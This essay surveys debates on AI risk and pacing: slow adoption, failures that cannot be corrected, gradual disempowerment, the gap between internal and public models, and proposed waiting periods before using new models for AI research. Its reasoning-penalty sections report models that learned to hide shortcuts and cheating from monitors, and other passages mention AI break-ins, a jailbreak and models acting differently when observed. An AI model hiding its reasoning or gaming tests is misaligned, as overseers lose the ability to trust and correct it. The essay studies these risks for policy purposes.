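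Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect society to have plenty of time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between how fast AI methods improve and how fast people adopt them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

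Slow adoption gives organizations many chances to notice a fault before they depend on a system. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone would put AI in charge of something important before it had proved reliable at less important work. They also favor resilience, meaning defenses that limit damage from accidents and attacks whichever model is involved. For example, an email provider can block phishing messages no matter how the sender wrote them. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few approved developers, partly because everyone would then be exposed to the same developers' faults.

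The history of robotaxis partly supports them, since Waymo spent 11 years on development before it offered driverless rides to the public. But success at small tasks can be misleading. Waymo's confirmation requests worked in minor power cuts but failed in a large one. Adoption can also be very fast when it only requires a software update, as when OpenAI gave hundreds of millions of people a faulty version of GPT-4o within about a day.

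AI companies are the biggest exception to slow adoption. They can use a new model in their own research without first persuading cautious customers, such as hospitals or banks, to buy it. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, though Bot Mutiny reports that METR considers this figure very uncertain. METR also found that AI working entirely by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

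### Failures nobody can learn from

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that learning from failure will stop working altogether. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers can test their safety methods only on AI systems too weak to overpower humanity, but must then rely on those methods with the first system that is strong enough to do so. If the methods fail then, nobody will be left to correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but can't reach for repairs afterwards.

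Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk*, objected that it does too little to show that AI's abilities will jump suddenly. If abilities rise gradually, the last safe system should closely resemble the first dangerous one. A system that isn't quite strong enough might also attempt something harmful and fail, which would warn people. The break-ins by AI models into real computer systems in 2026 were warnings of this kind, and developers responded by tightening their security.

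Even with gradual progress, there is a first system whose failure people could not survive. Suppose that ten generations of AI, starting with that one, each have a 2% chance of such a failure. The total risk is about 18%. If developers learn enough from each safe generation to halve the risk of the next, the total falls to about 4%. About half of that remaining risk comes from the first generation, which developers can prepare for only by studying weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk at that step is far higher than 2%. A good record with weaker systems is poor evidence against their view if the dangerous system has abilities that the weaker ones lacked.

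### Problems that correction hides

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that trial and error corrects only the problems people notice. In one of his examples, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion power generator. The design works but is also easy to turn into a bomb. Testing whether the generator produces power would never reveal that danger.

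Wide release is a partial answer, because many people with different purposes will examine the same system, as ChatGPT's users did with GPT-4o. But Wentworth also argued that correction can make problems harder to see. Training an AI system on people's approval rewards it for looking good, which it can do by concealing its faults.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut-taking penalty to a model's written reasoning, the notes it writes while working out an answer. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

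One accidental run can show that this happens, but not how often, and it rules out other causes less well than a planned comparison would. But a deliberate experiment makes the explanation more convincing. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model for reasoning openly about cheating on programming tasks. The model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

Neither case shows that every correction hides problems. If a developer repairs a test so that the shortcut no longer works, training does not reward the model for concealing the shortcut. The risk of hiding problems is greatest when developers use the same signal to train a model and to check it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the risk researcher Cotra (2026) raises a similar doubt about companies' published safety scores, because it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models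 to game the tests.

### Losing influence without an accident

Some harms might never produce a failure that anyone could correct. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. A government funded by oil revenue needs taxpayers less and is often less responsive to them. If AI systems do most of the work, Kulveit and colleagues expect many institutions to have less reason to serve people.

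Each step might be reasonable on its own. A company replaces some of its staff because AI is cheaper, and its competitors do the same to survive. The companies' owners gain wealth and political influence, and may use it to weaken laws that protect human workers. No single release causes the change, so a rule that stops releases after a serious incident would never apply. An A/B test would miss it too, because people with and without the new model live in the same economy.

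Slow change also gives people time to respond by voting for different policies, and AI advisers that serve them faithfully could help them understand what companies and governments are doing. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and politics, which would reveal any decline. So far their argument is mainly a forecast. Patel (2026) writes in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that labor-market data do not yet show AI automating any white-collar jobs from start to finish.

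### Models that only their developers use

The public cannot adapt to a model it has never seen, and outsiders cannot find its faults. Testing before public release may also come too late. METR, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), contrasted AI with products such as cars. Companies test cars before sale because the main danger is to the customer, but an AI model can do harm while its developer is still the only one using it. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who study AI policy, told Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed."

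In its work at Anthropic, METR charted the company's internal and public models on AECI, an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, calculated from this chart that the internal models were about 5 points ahead of the public ones, on average, between late February and late September 2026. The gap was 5.4 points after allowing for the weeks when Claude Fable 5 was unavailable.

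According to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), the strongest model in METR's report was the unreleased Model 4, which scored 178.6. The released models Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 174.5 and 172.5. Model 4's lead over Opus 5.5 was about twice Opus 5.5's lead over Mythos 5.1. The scores do not show how much more dangerous Model 4 would be, because they cover well-specified tasks and METR is unsure how closely they track ability in the wider world.

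The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap in ability between companies' internal and public models to grow. Even if the delay between internal and public use stays the same, doubling the pace of progress doubles the gap. Patel thinks the delay will grow too, because before a public release a company has to build safeguards, deal with lawyers and cloud providers, and train the model for tasks such as making slides, none of which its own researchers need. The company may also fear that each new model will anger workers and invite regulation.

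Companies may also come to depend less on outside customers. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel citing a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness. The firm estimates that Anthropic itself accounts for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026, and that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. If these estimates are right, much of the experience with Claude that matters for safety now comes from inside Anthropic.

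### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, and that developers should slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) sets out his principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models.

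Under this limit, a developer would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend substantially. Amodei also wants developers to assess the risks whenever they begin using a new frontier model internally, and governments to be able to block that use.

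Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It is also delaying a pretraining run by six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a new model. OpenAI published its own principles on the same day, which Mowshowitz (2026) covers in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* under "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace". According to Cotra, by September both companies had already reported slowing some of their training for safety reasons.

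Lifland, who estimated how much time these waits would gain, works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses that organization's model, so the two sets of estimates are not independent.

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
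|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days | About 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The delays to the two later milestones are longer than a single waiting period because each new model has to wait. All the delays are still fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland estimates that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks would gain only two or three days, and thinks this is a slight underestimate. Lifland's estimates for the 60-to-90-day wait assume that it applies to every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer making many small improvements might never have to wait.

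The mathematician Olle Häggström called Anthropic's 14-day waiting period inadequate. After Amodei's first essay, Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wrote that his comparison should have said 85 instead of 50. Lifland is more positive about the waiting period, partly because it lets a company practice this form of restraint, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress.

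They disagree with Amodei partly about how much developers can learn in the time gained. Amodei writes that "with the right choices" people can make the risks of AI very small. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Several extra months could be very valuable if careful engineering is enough, but if nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent system, that is probably too little time to find out.

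A short wait also reveals little about slow harms. If a harm takes a year on average to appear, about 4% of the eventual cases would appear within 14 days and about 22% within 90 days. During Amodei's waiting period the public may not have the model at all, in which case outsiders could not find even the harms that appear quickly.

### Public release before internal research

Patel's amendment would make the waiting period a public trial. No company could use a model to help build its successor until the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. Developers could still take as long as they needed to add safeguards before release. A week earlier, Brinton had suggested a similar rule that would let companies use only publicly released models for their own research and development.

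Patel argues that this would give developers more practice at correcting faults and show the public and governments how capable AI has become. He also thinks it would prevent the leading company from gaining too much power and make companies less inclined to race. The rule would give companies a reason of their own to release models, because a developer that wanted to use its best model for research would first have to make it safe enough for the public.

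The obvious objection is misuse. Suppose that one person in 10 million would try to build a biological weapon and could defeat a model's safeguards. A public model with 500 million users would have about 50 such users, while a company with 5,000 employees would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of employing such a person. Misuse during a 90-day trial could then cause irreversible harm before anyone learned from the trial. The jailbreak that Amazon researchers found in Fable shows how hard it is to rule out weaknesses in safeguards, though this one seems to have added little danger.

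Patel replies that a company that can't trust its safeguards with the public should trust them even less with AI research, since building a successor is far more dangerous than any public use. If its monitors can't detect a model helping someone make a weapon, they may also fail to detect a model corrupting its successor's training data or leaving weaknesses in its security. This reply is strong when the problem is unreliable monitoring, but less convincing when the problem is malicious users, because a company can choose its employees but not its public users.

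AdamYedidia finds Patel's argument convincing overall and agrees that developers should take the lower-stakes risk first. But he is less convinced that a period of public use without apparent failures would be strong evidence that a model is safe to use for AI research. At a billion conversations a day, 90 days without a failure would rule out, with 95% confidence, any noticeable failure that occurs more than about once in 30 billion conversations. That is impressive evidence about conversations with the public, but much weaker evidence about agents that work for weeks inside a company with access to its training data and computer systems.

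The public might not test the abilities that the developer would use internally. Patel suggests that public models could refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals can't use them for it during the wait. The trial would then leave out that research, which is the work it was meant to clear the model for. He also says that public use of Fable could allow Anthropic to use Mythos internally. But Fable's good behavior in public would partly reflect safeguards that Mythos lacks. A model that can tell the public from its developer's researchers might also behave differently with each.

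Public release is therefore the safer first step if the main danger is an AI system that secretly works against its developer, and internal use is safer if the main danger is people misusing the system. As a compromise, a company can let outside evaluators study a model while it is used internally, without giving millions of people access to it. Amodei wants to require developers to give these evaluators roughly the same access as employees have.

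METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic were a version of this arrangement, and they gave the public information about models it could not use. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did not want the information to help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust, whereas anyone can test a public model.
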